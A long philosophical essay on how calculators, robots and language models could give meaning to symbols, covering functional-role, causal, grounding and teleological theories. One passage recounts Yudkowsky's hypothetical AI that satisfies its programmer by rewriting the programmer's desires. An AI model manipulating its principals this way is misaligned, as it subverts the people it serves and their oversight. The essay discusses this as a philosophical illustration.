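The symbols in the table may still mean something. Within its range, the table relates "twenty-one", "sixteen" and "thirty-seven" exactly as the adder does, and many people know their multiplication tables by rote without anyone doubting that they know what "seven" means. But the parable does show that a role theorist has to decide how much of the machine counts as part of a symbol's role. If only the relations between inputs and outputs count, the table and the adder give their symbols the same meaning for small numbers. If the steps in between count too, the adder's symbols have a much richer role. There is also a stronger case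 that they are about numbers in general, because the adder's method extends to numbers of any length, while the table covers only a limited range.

### Two programs and a hailstorm

Having some role is clearly not enough for a symbol to stand for a number. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this problem in a LessWrong post, *What does a calculator mean by "2"?*, which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 7 February 2011. The post compares two algorithms, A and B. For A, as for an ordinary calculator, "2" means something. B also takes in and puts out symbols, but it handles "2" blindly. Dai doesn't think it helps to say that what B means by "2" is the way B manipulates it.

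A role theorist can agree that B's "2" has a role but deny that it is the role of a number. Suppose B outputs "3" whenever it receives "2". If it also turned "1" into "2" and "3" into "4", we could describe it as adding one. But if it outputs "2" when it receives the letter Q, it is working as a cipher, and nothing it does with "2" resembles arithmetic.

A commenter on the post was not convinced that A and B differ so much. Whenever B outputs "3", there was a "2" in the input, so an observer can learn something from the output. In that respect B's symbols communicate something just as A's do, though what they communicate is different. Both programs are short and need little memory, and one is only slightly more complicated than the other. (The commenter added that neither could mean something as a person does, partly because neither has goals.)

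The commenter describes indication, and B may be better at it than A. If B replaces each symbol with a different one, we can work out the whole input from the output. An adder loses information, since 5 could have come from 2 + 3 or from 1 + 4. So if "2" stands for a number in A and not in B, the reason must be that the steps A takes match the relations between numbers, not that A's output carries more information about its input.

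Another commenter proposed that the "2" a calculator outputs gets its meaning from the algorithm that produces it, while the "2" it takes as input gets its meaning from the algorithm that uses it. This fits the ordinary calculator well, because the adder both uses and produces 2 as a number. It also allows a symbol to have different meanings as an output and as an input. If we wired a calculator's display to a vending machine, the calculator would produce 5 as the sum of 2 and 3, and the vending machine might use it to release a bag of crisps from slot 5.

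A reply to this proposal describes a calculator lying in a hailstorm, with hail pressing its keys at random. The hailstorm presumably doesn't mean anything by "2", but the adder processes a 2 the same way whether a hailstone or a finger enters it. If the hail happens to hit 2, +, 3 and =, the display will show 5. On a functional-role theory, the 2 inside the machine therefore still stands for two, but there is no speaker meaning because nobody entered the sum. Wittgenstein imagined a case with even less purpose, in which the calculating machine itself had come into existence by accident.

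### Why the thread was about "should"

The people in this discussion were mainly interested in what people mean by "should" and "right", rather than in calculators themselves. As Dai described Yudkowsky's view, these words refer to properties of a particular computation, roughly an idealised version of the speaker's own moral reasoning. If that is correct, it matters how a computation comes to mean anything by its symbols, and a calculator is an easy example to start with.

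The commenter who separated inputs from outputs thought the distinction helped. We know fairly well how people use moral judgements, since they mostly do what they judge to be moral, so perhaps this use gives the judgements their meaning. The hailstorm example was meant to show that this leaves out how the judgements are produced. If that process is as random as hail, perhaps they don't really mean anything, even though we act on them. Someone replied by asking whether "I see a red circle" would have no meaning if a person's surroundings were nothing but confusion. That suggests a sentence can keep its meaning when noise has caused it, though the person who says it would have little reason to believe it.

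Yudkowsky had used calculators to explain his view of "right" three years earlier. *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) describes two of them, each of which receives the keys 2, + and 3. One tries to compute "What is 2 + 3?", and the other tries to compute what this very calculator outputs when someone presses those keys. If we call the output *o*, the conditions for a correct answer are:

- For the calculator that asks about the sum: *o* = 2 + 3
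- For the calculator that asks about its own output: *o* = *o*

Only 5 meets the condition for the sum. If the calculator displays 6, it has made a mistake, because the sum of 2 and 3 doesn't depend on what the calculator displays. Any number meets the condition about the calculator's own output, because displaying a number, whether 6 or 900, makes it the correct answer. A calculator with that condition can't make an error, and for the same reason nobody could learn anything about arithmetic from it.

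Yudkowsky worried about an AI instructed to do what its programmer wants. In his example, the AI scores a world with twenty units of something the programmer wants weakly at 20, and a world with thirty units of something the programmer wants strongly at 60. If what the programmer wants now is hard to get, the AI can do better by changing the programmer into someone who strongly wants iron atoms, which are easy to supply. Like the calculator whose question is about its own output, the AI would make its own answer correct. Yudkowsky argues that when people think about right and wrong, they instead ask a fixed question, such as how to keep their friends from getting hurt or how everyone can have more fun, although the full question is too complicated for them to write down.

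Dai (2011), in *Another Argument Against Eliezer's Meta-Ethics*, posted two days before the piece on calculators, doubted that Yudkowsky's account of "right" could keep the question fixed. Suppose "right" refers to what an idealised Yudkowsky would conclude. Dai thought it implausible that this idealised Yudkowsky doesn't use the word himself. If he uses it with a different meaning, the real Yudkowsky should conclude that his theory of the word is mistaken. If he uses it with the same meaning and asks whether he should save someone, he will notice that the answer is yes if he thinks it is yes, which in effect makes him the calculator that asks about its own output.

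A commenter called jimrandomh denied that there was a circle. The idealised self could be a function that takes a statement and returns a score for how good it is. If the word "right" comes up while the function is running, the word means "what I am eventually going to output". Thinking "X is right" while evaluating X then just finishes the calculation, and asking whether Y is right starts another one, much as a calculator works out 2 + 3 on the way to 2 + 3 + 4. This causes no trouble as long as the chain of calculations ends. Dai called it perhaps the most promising solution, but wondered what "right" would mean in such a function while it was evaluating an argument about ethical theory itself, such as whether to maximise average or total welfare. The reply removes the endless loop, but it is less clear that it leaves room for error, because whatever the function finally outputs counts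 as right.

### Which role sets the standard

Functional-role theories face the same difficulty with numerals. If the role of "5" includes everything a machine does with it, then whatever the machine does helps to fix what "5" means, and nothing it does could count as a misuse. A commenter on another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, puts the point in physical terms: "No collection of particles can be mistaken as to its own behavior." When a cosmic ray makes a calculator give a wrong answer, all its parts still obey the laws of physics. We call this a malfunction because we are holding the calculator to some other standard.

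A role theorist could reply that only a symbol's normal role counts. The cosmic ray disturbs one calculation out of millions, and the others show what the machine does when nothing interferes. This reply handles rare accidents but not regular mistakes. If the Artificial Arithmeticians enter 38 for "twenty-one plus sixteen" and their factory copies the table into a million calculators, then 38 is the normal answer. We can still notice that 38 doesn't fit the other entries, such as 37 for "twenty plus seventeen". But to call 38 a mistake, we have to know which function the machine is supposed to compute, so Kripke's point about malfunctions applies again.

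One comment on Dai's calculator post proposed a standard for meaning that doesn't depend on an outsider. Under this proposal, the meaning of the part of an agent that detects instances of a concept is how that part should work, in the agent's own judgment. Someone who has been carrying digits wrongly can discover the mistake and correct it, so we can compare what they do now with what they would do after the correction. An ordinary calculator can't revise its own circuits, so the proposal provides no standard for what its "5" means. It might provide one for a system that can check and correct its own work.

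### Extending role theories to language models

In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill used conceptual role theory to argue that language models already had some meaning. They were answering critics such as Bender and Koller, who in 2020 had compared a system trained only on text to an octopus that eavesdrops on two people and learns to use their words without seeing what the words are about. Bender and Koller argued that knowing how people use "coconut" alongside other words wouldn't help the octopus pick out a coconut.

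Piantadosi and Hill begin their reply by questioning whether meaning depends so heavily on reference, the relation between a word and the things it picks out. "Justice" refers to no obvious object, and people understand "perpetual motion machine" even though no such machine can exist. They also ask us to imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent. People recognise all of these as postage stamps without having thought of them before, so their concept of a stamp can't come from a list of examples. They know, roughly, that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have it delivered.

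If this is what meaning consists in, nobody can rule it out from how engineers trained a system or what they trained it to do. One has to look at how the system's internal states are related. A language model represents words as long lists of numbers, which we can picture as points in a space, and their positions reflect relations such as the scale from small to big. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement.

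Some of their evidence bears directly on whether roles can fix reference. Researchers had matched the words of two languages by comparing the patterns that text-based models had learned for each, without using any translations. So a large and irregular network of relations can leave much less room for reinterpretation than addition does. But this method matches words only with other words, so a person who could read neither French nor English might learn from it that "eau" goes with "water" and still not know that either word has to do with the stuff in rivers.

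Colour words are a similar case. One study found that a model trained only on text had recovered much of the geometry of colour (which colours are close to which). In another, models could match their own structure to the real one after a few examples linking words to what they describe. Piantadosi and Hill take this to suggest that the models already had the right relations. That seems fair, but the examples supplied the link to actual colours.

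Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, which matters for some words and not for others. They expect models to come closer to human understanding as the models gain senses and the ability to act. They compare the octopus to people who don't know that water is H₂O, who lack part of the concept but still mean something by "water". The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks the octopus has no grasp of "coconut" at all, but a weaker account of what the octopus lacks, because people who knew nothing of chemistry could still drink water, wash in it and point to it.

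## Meaning from causal contact with things

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that computers lacked contact with the things their symbols stand for, such as the contact people have with water when they drink it or point to it, even if they know no chemistry. He drew a sharp line between people and machines in *Machines and the Mental*, a 1985 address to the American Philosophical Association. Dennett (1988) notes in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* that Dretske admitted to lacking many specialised skills, but said that even the most sophisticated computers "do lack something that is essential".

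### The connection Dretske asked for

Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, uses an example to explain what a computer's symbols lack. Most people who believe that dogs are animals have seen and heard dogs, and the sight of one can bring the word "dog" to mind. A computer can store the same fact in the programming language Prolog as animal(X) :- dog(X), which a programmer would read as "any dog is an animal". But no dog has ever caused the computer to produce its symbol "dog". The line is a sign for us because we can read it as being about dogs, but it is not a sign for the computer, because nothing connects its symbol with dogs.

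Searle had also held that a computer's symbols mean something only to people. Hauser thinks Searle's version of this claim amounts to saying that computers are not conscious, which nobody can check from outside. Dretske's version concerns a connection that engineers could look for and perhaps build. Dretske requires that some of a machine's symbols be "actual signs of the conditions they signify", meaning that they indicate those conditions. If a computer had a camera and a program that reliably put "dog" into memory whenever a dog was in view, that symbol would meet this requirement.

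But Dretske did not think sensors were enough for belief. Beckermann, in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, examines Dretske's main example, a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana. A brain state that occurs when marijuana is near makes the dog's tail move. The officer who sees the tail wag comes to believe there is marijuana in the suitcase, but Dretske denied that the dog believes this. The dog's brain state does mean that marijuana is present, but "it isn't the fact that it means this that explains the tail movement". Dretske held that when a person smells marijuana and wags a finger to report it, the meaning of the inner state does help explain the movement. A computer with a dog-detecting camera would be in the same position as the police dog.

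Dretske used the example of a doorbell to explain how a meaning could cause a bodily movement. On his account, the ring means that someone is at the door because the two regularly go together. Exposure to this correlation changes how a person's nervous system responds to the next ring. So the correlation that gives the ring its meaning also helps to explain why the person gets up.

Beckermann objects that the same is true of dogs. Suppose a dog, Hasso, has often heard a bell when there was food in the kitchen, and so runs to the kitchen when it rings. If the owner starts to ring the bell only when it is raining, the ring now indicates rain, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann concludes that behaviour depends on the meaning an animal or person associates with a sign, not on the meaning the sign actually has.

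Dretske could reply that the old correlation explains what Hasso does because it shaped the response. This seems right, but the distinction is then between systems that have learned from a correlation and systems that have not, and no longer between people on one side and dogs and machines on the other. An ordinary calculator has learned nothing, because the way its circuits work never changes. A neural network might count as having learned, since training changes its settings.

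*Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes, reports that Dretske later came to attribute original intentionality even to simple devices, such as a compass from a hardware shop. The needle indicates north whether or not anyone reads it. But if a nearby magnet pulls the needle aside, it stops indicating north, just as spots caused by an allergy don't mean measles. Something more has to be true of the compass before we can say its needle is wrong.

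### Hauser's two replies

Hauser, whose larger aim is to show that a pocket calculator thinks, makes two replies to Dretske. One is that requiring perceptual contact excludes too many people. Someone blind from birth has never seen red, and someone deaf from birth has never heard a pitch, so it would seem that they can mean nothing by "red" or "pitch". Yet a blind person can know that fire engines are red, that red is a colour, and roughly what colours are, namely qualities that depend on how things reflect light and that relate to sight as tones relate to hearing. Hauser also mentions the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller. It would be absurd to say that most of the words in her books meant something to her readers but little or nothing to her.

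This reply shows that a word can have meaning for someone who has never perceived what it stands for, but it doesn't show that a system could do without any contact with the world. Keller could touch things, and other people spelled words into her hand. Hauser concedes that a person may need some links to the world, for some words, before they can mean anything by any word.

Hauser's other reply concerns numbers, which nobody perceives and which don't seem to cause anything. If "2" must be causally linked to the number two in order to mean it, then people can't mean two by it either. He thinks the only plausible way to save Dretske's view is to require an ability to apply numerals to things, as we do when we count. To mean two by "2", one would then have to produce "2" reliably when faced with a pair of objects or events.

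The events can also be internal. A person cut off from all external sensation could still count their breaths, or the times they carried a digit in a long mental sum. If that is enough for people, Hauser argues, then a calculator that can count key presses or the steps of a loop (a set of instructions that the chip repeats) has enough contact with reality to mean two by 10, the binary numeral for two.

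### What a count of key presses indicates

Whether this works depends on how the counting is connected with the numerals. Suppose a chip counts the digits someone has entered, so that it can ignore a ninth. After two digits the counter holds 0010, which indicates two presses. But when someone presses the 2 key to begin a sum, 0010 appears in a different register after a single press, and there it does not indicate two of anything. If the machine never uses the count in its sums, the count can hardly give the numeral its meaning.

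Some calculators use the same numerals to count events and to add. On many models, if you enter 0 + 1 and press = repeatedly, the display counts the presses, showing 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is some evidence against the interpretation that doubles every number, on which "2" names four and every addition still comes out true. Since the display shows "2" after two presses, the numeral seems to fit two better than four.

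The causal link does not quite rule out reading "2" as four. Every press closes an electrical contact and then opens it again, so two presses change the contact four times. The "2" appears after four changes as reliably as it appears after two presses, and a stubborn defender of the doubled reading could say that the machine is counting changes.

A worn key raises the problem of malfunctions again. Its contact may bounce and close twice in one press, so the display advances by two. That is the right number of closings but the wrong number of presses, and we cannot tell from the correlation which of them the display is supposed to count.

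If a calculator's state occurs only after two button presses, nothing shows that it stands for the number two rather than for two presses. A child who understands "two" can use it for buttons, stairs and days, and can work out that two buttons and three buttons make five. A calculator that used the same numerals to count both presses and loop steps would be slightly closer to this understanding.

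Counting makes "2" indicate two presses, but does not by itself make it mean two. Hauser still meets the demand he quotes from Dretske, which is only that some symbols be signs of the conditions they signify. The calculator fails the stricter test from the doorbell example, because no correlation between numerals and presses has changed how it works.

### Symbols for the machine's own parts

A machine that counts its own steps is in contact with something inside itself. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman, writing in the same year as Dretske, took such internal contact to be the simplest case of meaning. In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, he asks how someone who uses a symbol for an object could be related to that object other than by using the symbol. This is hard to explain if the object is far away, long dead or imaginary, but much easier if it is part of the machine.

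When a computer follows an instruction to fetch the contents of memory location 12, the 12 causes it to act on that location and no other. According to Sloman, the symbol refers to the location, for the machine, because it makes the machine's activities involve that location. Similarly, a symbol denotes an action if it makes the machine perform that action. By this standard, the calculator's code for + has a better claim to meaning than its code for 2, because it triggers an addition in the chip regardless of what anyone thinks it stands for.

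Sloman holds that a machine's numerals can refer to numbers if the machine handles them in the way characteristic of counting and adding. He thinks this is close to the core of what a young child understands by number words, which the child first memorises as a sequence and uses to count. This view combines functional role with the kind of contact Hauser had in mind. Sloman therefore thinks that computers, unlike filing cabinets, themselves attach a primitive sort of meaning to their symbols.

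But Sloman's definition has the same trouble with errors as functional-role theories. If a fault sends the computer to location 13 whenever the instruction contains 12, then by this definition 12 seems to refer to location 13, and the machine has made no mistake. Sloman sees the start of a richer notion of truth in programs that check and correct their stored information, but an ordinary calculator doesn't do this.

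### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the *symbol grounding problem*, which asks how symbols that a system handles only by their shapes could have meaning for the system itself, and not just for the people who interpret them. Harnad compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads to more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never gets from the words to the things they refer to, such as chairs.

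Harnad (1990), in *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors*, argues that for a robot's symbols to mean something without an interpreter, the robot would have to be able to pick out, handle, name and describe the objects they refer to as well as a person can, using what its senses receive from those objects. If people matched the symbols with the objects instead, the connection would still depend on an interpreter. Harnad also doubts that such a robot could be built by simply adding sensors to an ordinary computer, because he expects most of the work inside it to be something other than symbol manipulation. An abacus fails this test completely, since it "does not have a mind for numbers" even though we can interpret it as adding.

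The computer scientist Michael Dyer, whom Harnad was answering, denied that real objects were necessary. In *Intentionality and Computationalism*, he argues that a word like "chair" needs a link only to an internal representation whose parts are related as the parts of real chairs are. The representation would include legs, for example, and the fact that wooden chairs can give people splinters. If a robot seemed to need a world to see and touch, programmers could simulate one and compute the signals the robot's eyes and limbs would have sent. Dyer also thought that a conversation in text could test for grounding. One of his questions is how much of your face you can touch with your right hand after passing it behind your neck.

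Harnad replies that a simulated environment gives only simulated grounding, just as a simulated aeroplane gives only simulated flight. This is convincing for chairs, because a program that has dealt only with simulated chairs has been in contact with records in a computer's memory. On Sloman's definition, its word "chair" would refer to those records.

The reply is less convincing for numbers. If the simulated room contains four chairs, there are four records in memory, and a program that goes through them one by one has counted four real things. Unlike simulated flight, simulated counting seems to be the real activity. A calculator's symbols may therefore need much less contact with the outside world than "chair" does to have meaning, as Hauser thought, even if counting alone doesn't determine what they mean.

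### The octopus and the vector grounding problem

Language models produce text about chairs and coconuts as well as numbers, so Harnad's problem fully applies to them. The best-known version of the problem is Bender and Koller's story of an eavesdropping octopus. Two people stranded on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable, and the octopus listens in. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers both of them itself.

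Bender and Koller expected the castaways to discover the octopus when it failed to answer questions about unfamiliar uses of concrete objects, such as how to build a catapult for coconuts. Language models now answer such questions well, so Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell the story so that the castaways might never notice the change. The worry about meaning remains, because even a perfect reply about coconuts could have its meaning only in the mind of the person who reads it.

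Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *vector grounding problem*, since a language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, and not on separate symbols with fixed shapes. They ask how these vectors could refer to things in the world without relying on anyone's interpretation. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, for which Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, gives short definitions:

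| Kind of grounding | What it links a representation to | An example for "coconut" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | the thing it is about | coconuts themselves |
| Sensorimotor | sensory or motor representations | a memory of how a coconut feels |
| Relational | other linguistic representations | "palm", "milk", "shell" |
| Communicative | other speakers' usage, so as to reach common ground | two castaways settling what to call one |
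| Epistemic | a body of knowledge | an encyclopedia entry |

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding can solve the problem. A memory of how a coconut feels and an encyclopedia entry are themselves representations, so we can ask what makes each one about coconuts. Two speakers can settle on a word for coconuts only if they can already think or talk about them. Cojocariu agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

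The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must be causally related to something in the world in a way that makes it carry information about that thing. It must also have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information.

Some critics think that language models fail the condition about information. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a model trained purely on text has no information about the things that words refer to. That seems too strong, because someone who has read nothing but tide tables still has information about the sea, whose movements shaped the tables. In a post about the final paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, though text-trained models learn about everything this way and people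 do not. Sloman had already compared a computer with only a screen and keyboard to a palaeontologist, who has never seen a dinosaur but can refer to one through fossils.

The octopus also has an indirect link of this kind. Coconuts caused some of the castaways' messages, and those messages shaped what the octopus learned. But the telegraph cable carried the same messages, and nobody thinks the cable meant anything by them. So a causal chain is not enough for meaning, and the condition about selection is supposed to supply what is missing.

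Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case is further training that rewards factual accuracy. If an internal state survives this training because it helps the model give true answers, it survives because of how it relates to the world. They suggest more cautiously that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have developed internal states that track the pieces' positions and affect which moves the models predict.

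*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, disputes the argument from further training. It argues that the first stage of training produces states that represent which words occur together, and that further training shifts these states towards representing what people believe. If the people who score the answers share a false belief, they will reward the model for repeating it. This objection is weaker when an automatic test scores the answers. A program that checks sums rewards "5" as the answer to 2 + 3 whether or not anyone believes it, as long as the program adds correctly.

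Wojciech Kryszak, a commenter on the post, objects that engineers also tune the controllers that keep machines at a set speed or temperature, and keep the settings that guide the machine successfully. If that is enough for content, it is hard to see what is special about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the comparison, since they say a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language.

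In *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Schweizer denies that anything has original intentionality, including human minds. We can usefully describe the metal strip in a thermostat as representing the temperature, but on his view this is a convention, and the strip is not literally about anything. If he is right, there is no grounding problem to solve, but most people are more confident that their thoughts are about things than they are of any theory that denies it.

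### Images, tools and action

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that cameras and robot arms are neither necessary nor sufficient to give a system's symbols meaning, contrary to what the demand for perceptual contact suggests. A model that takes in images may have learned only about patterns of pixels. If a language model turns spoken requests into commands for a robot, and a separate controller moves the limbs, the language model's states need not have gained any new link to the world.

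Newer robot systems are a better case. Google's Gemini Robotics and the π models from the company Physical Intelligence learn from a combination of images, language, the positions of the robot's joints and records of its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training keeps at least some of these systems' internal states because they help the system choose actions that bring about the right result. Whether a state helps a robot pick up a cup depends on where the cup is, not on what people have written about cups. Such a system is also closer to Dretske's doorbell than a camera alone would be, because a correlation with the world has changed how it responds.

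Tools also change a language model's contact with the world. Without them, "It is raining in Oslo" is at best a guess from old text. If the model looks up a weather report first, today's rain helps cause the sentence, and the sentence can indicate rain. But this doesn't by itself give "rain" a meaning it lacked before. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, that depends on whether training selected the model's states for carrying information about rain.

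It is also unclear which part of such a system would have the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention the language model, a planning module, the loop in which the model uses its tools, and the temporary state of the whole system. They suggest that different components may have different contents because each has its own history and function. When a language model sends 2 + 3 to a calculator program and puts the result in an email, the 5 in the program and the 5 in the email could therefore get their meanings in different ways.

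## Meaning from designers, users and selection

Suppose a short circuit develops in the calculator's adder. The carry into the first column, normally low, is now always high, so the chip adds an extra 1 to every sum. When someone enters 2 + 2, the display shows 5.

Almost anyone would call this an error, although the chip does exactly what a device for computing *a* + *b* + 1 should do. If we count a high voltage as 0, the healthy circuit computed *a* + *b* + 1 and the faulty one computes *a* + *b*, so the fault even looks like a repair. As Kripke pointed out, we have to know which program a machine is running before we can say that it has broken down. The standard for correct operation might come from the calculator's makers, its users, or the history that explains why it exists.

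### The designer's intention

Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, points out that a circuit diagram that comes with a clothes dryer describes how the makers meant the dryer to work, not how that particular dryer actually works. This is why the diagram helps with repairs. The calculator's diagram shows a low voltage at the first carry, so a technician who finds a high one has found a fault.

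The diagram could itself contain a mistake. If an engineer drew the first carry as permanently high, every calculator from the factory would match the diagram and show 5 for 2 + 2. But designers have general intentions as well as detailed ones. The engineer wanted the calculators to add, and they would fail to do that even though they matched the diagram.

The designers' intentions can also settle whether "5" stands for five or ten, which the machine's workings left open. The designers chose numerals that their customers already read in the usual way, and they meant the display to give sums in that notation. However, this explains the display's content by the content of the designers' thoughts. An account of original intentionality can't explain content this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes, because the functions it appeals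 to must not depend on anyone's intentions.

Dennett doubts that the maker is the final authority even on artefacts. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. If we insist that it is really a watch, we are describing what its maker wanted more than what it is good for.

### The users' practice

Suppose a fencing company buys some of the faulty calculators. A straight fence with 2 + 2 panels needs 5 posts, one more than the number of panels, so the workers use the calculators to decide how many posts to order. The short circuit is still there, but 5 is now the right answer to their question, and a calculator that showed 4 would leave them one post short.

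In Part V of *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines one with neither a maker nor a user. It has come into existence by accident, and it produces the product of 25 and 20 when someone accidentally presses its knobs or an animal walks over it. Raleigh discusses the passage in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*.

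Wittgenstein addresses the question indirectly, writing that "it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also employed in mufti". *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games* (Lupacchini, 2026) quotes the same sentence. Mufti is the ordinary clothing of someone who usually wears a uniform, and here it stands for the use of signs outside mathematics. For example, a caretaker uses the numeral 500 from "25 × 20 = 500" to say how many chairs are needed for 25 rows of 20. Wittgenstein held that this outside use gives the signs their meaning and turns a game with signs into mathematics.

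In the second volume of *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1903), the logician Gottlob Frege argued against mathematicians who regarded arithmetic as a game with signs, much like chess. He said that arithmetic is a science rather than a game only because we can apply it, and that we can't apply a position in chess because it doesn't express a thought. Wittgenstein agreed that signs by themselves would be dead. But Lupacchini explains that Wittgenstein rejected the conclusion that something immaterial must bring them to life, and said that if anything is the life of a sign, it is the sign's use.

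The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* explains how, on Wittgenstein's view, use can make some answers wrong. Suppose a teacher asks people to do a new kind of multiplication, and 90 per cent of them do it the same way. The community can then adopt their result as correct and teach it to everybody, much as one might build a road where most walkers already cross a moor. From then on, answers can be right or wrong, and people judge other things by the rule. If two pebbles and three pebbles sometimes made six, we would conclude that pebbles are no good for teaching addition, not that 2 + 3 is sometimes 6. Likewise, if a calculator gave 6 for 2 + 3, we would conclude that the calculator was faulty.

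Wittgenstein denied that shared opinions make mathematics true, so on his view a community could not make 2 + 2 equal 5 by trusting faulty calculators. The agreement he had in mind is in what people do when they count, sort and arrange things. If a customer put two eggs in a basket and then two more, a shop that relied on the faulty calculator would charge for five, and somebody would notice the mistake.

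This kind of use also connects "5" with five things rather than ten, since a customer who asks for 5 eggs gets five. We could keep the doubled reading only by reinterpreting the rest of the language too, so that "egg" stood for half an egg.

Practice gives us a better standard than the designer's intention when the two conflict, as they do at the fencing company. But the people who count eggs and order posts already have thoughts about eggs and posts, so their practice can't explain where all meaning comes from unless it also explains those thoughts. Raleigh reads Wittgenstein as holding that practice at least partly explains them, because we can ascribe definite thoughts to people only when their words and actions fit together in a regular way. An ordinary calculator has no actions for its numerals to fit, but Raleigh thinks Wittgenstein left room for a machine whose words and actions do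 fit together in this way.

### Proper functions

Living things can malfunction although nobody designed them. The function of the brain's pineal gland is to secrete the hormone melatonin, even when damage stops it from secreting any. The usual explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a thing's *proper function* is whatever earlier things of its type did that caused them to be selected. Hearts make a sound as well as pumping blood, but they were selected because they pumped blood, so a silent heart that pumps well isn't malfunctioning.

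Millikan uses proper functions to explain what signs are about. One of her standard examples is a beaver that splashes its tail on the water to warn other beavers. We can work out what the splash means in three steps:

1. Identify what produces the sign and what responds to it. One beaver splashes, and the others dive for cover.
2. Find out how the response helped in the past, in a way that explains why beavers still respond like this. Diving saved them from predators.
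3. Ask what the sign had to correspond to for the response to help. There had to be danger nearby at the time of the splash.

The splash therefore means that there is danger here now, and it is false if there isn't. It can have this meaning even if most splashes are false alarms, since beavers still dive only because diving has sometimes helped them.

We can treat a calculator's display in the same way, with the chip as the producer and the person who reads it as the one who responds. Manufacturers kept making calculators of a given design because the display helped people with bills and measurements, and it helped because it showed the right sum. So when a calculator of that design shows 5 for 2 + 2, the display is false.

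The account can also cover sums that nobody has entered before. When an octopus matches a patch of seabed that no octopus has ever seen, the new pattern on its skin still has the function of camouflage, which it gets from the mechanism that produced it. The display after a new sum could similarly get its function from the chip. Grindrod has applied Millikan's ideas to language models, which also produce new combinations of signs.

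Millikan also meant her theory to answer the puzzle about plus and quus. A version of quus whose limit lies above every number anyone has entered fits the calculator's history as well as plus does. Millikan could reply that calculators succeeded because they gave sums, and that the limit played no part in their success.

Dretske reached a similar theory by starting from indication. Indication can't be mistaken, since a doorbell's ring indicates a visitor only if there is one. He later proposed that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. If a short circuit rings the bell, the ring misrepresents, because it has the function of indicating a visitor but doesn't indicate one. However, people gave the bell this function, and Dretske wanted functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes.

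He found a difficulty in certain ocean bacteria. Tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down to water with little oxygen, where they can survive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up to their death. We could say that their magnets have misrepresented where the safe water is, or that they have correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection seems to have favoured the magnets for indicating both, since they indicated safe water by indicating the field. On Millikan's approach they represent safe water, because the bacteria had to reach it for their movement to do them any good.

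Dretske's own solution relied on learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, its inner state can't just stand for a fixed list of signs. Learning also gives the state its function without an engineer.

Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between the learning period, when a state is still acquiring its meaning, and the time afterwards, when it can be mistaken. He questioned whether anything marks the end of the learning period. Slater (1990) also argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that learning doesn't make misrepresentation possible in the way Dretske needs. Dennett accepts Fodor's criticism and adds that if learning could give a state a natural function within one lifetime, evolution could do the same over the lifetime of a species.

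### Dennett's coin detector

Dennett thinks that human meaning depends on function just as a machine's does. His main example is a coin detector in an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the detector goes into a state he calls Q. Some worthless metal discs put it into the same state, and we count these as mistakes only because the machine's makers and owners want quarters.

Someone then moves the detector to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. Nothing inside the detector has changed, but the state that used to mean "US quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", and a US quarter counts as a fake.

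It is less clear when the meaning changes. Dennett thinks, as Millikan does, that this depends on selection. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose the detector because it could recognise quarter-balboas, then it correctly detects the first one it accepts. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once the owners notice that it is useful and start using it to detect quarter-balboas.

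Fodor thought the example was irrelevant to human minds, because an artefact has only derived intentionality. Dennett replies with a story about someone who wants to hibernate until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect their capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and deal with other robots. Dennett argues that if the robot's states have only derived intentionality because someone designed it to keep a person alive, then ours do too, because natural selection designed us as what Richard Dawkins calls "survival machines" for our genes. He also concludes that when the facts support more than one view of a state's function, there is no further fact about what the state means.

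Those who believe in original intentionality reject this last conclusion. Suppose Jones travels to a planet where animals called "schmorses" look just like horses, and he sees one. Fodor and Searle would say there is a fact about whether Jones believes he is seeing a horse, even if nobody can discover it, while Dennett thinks there may be no such fact.

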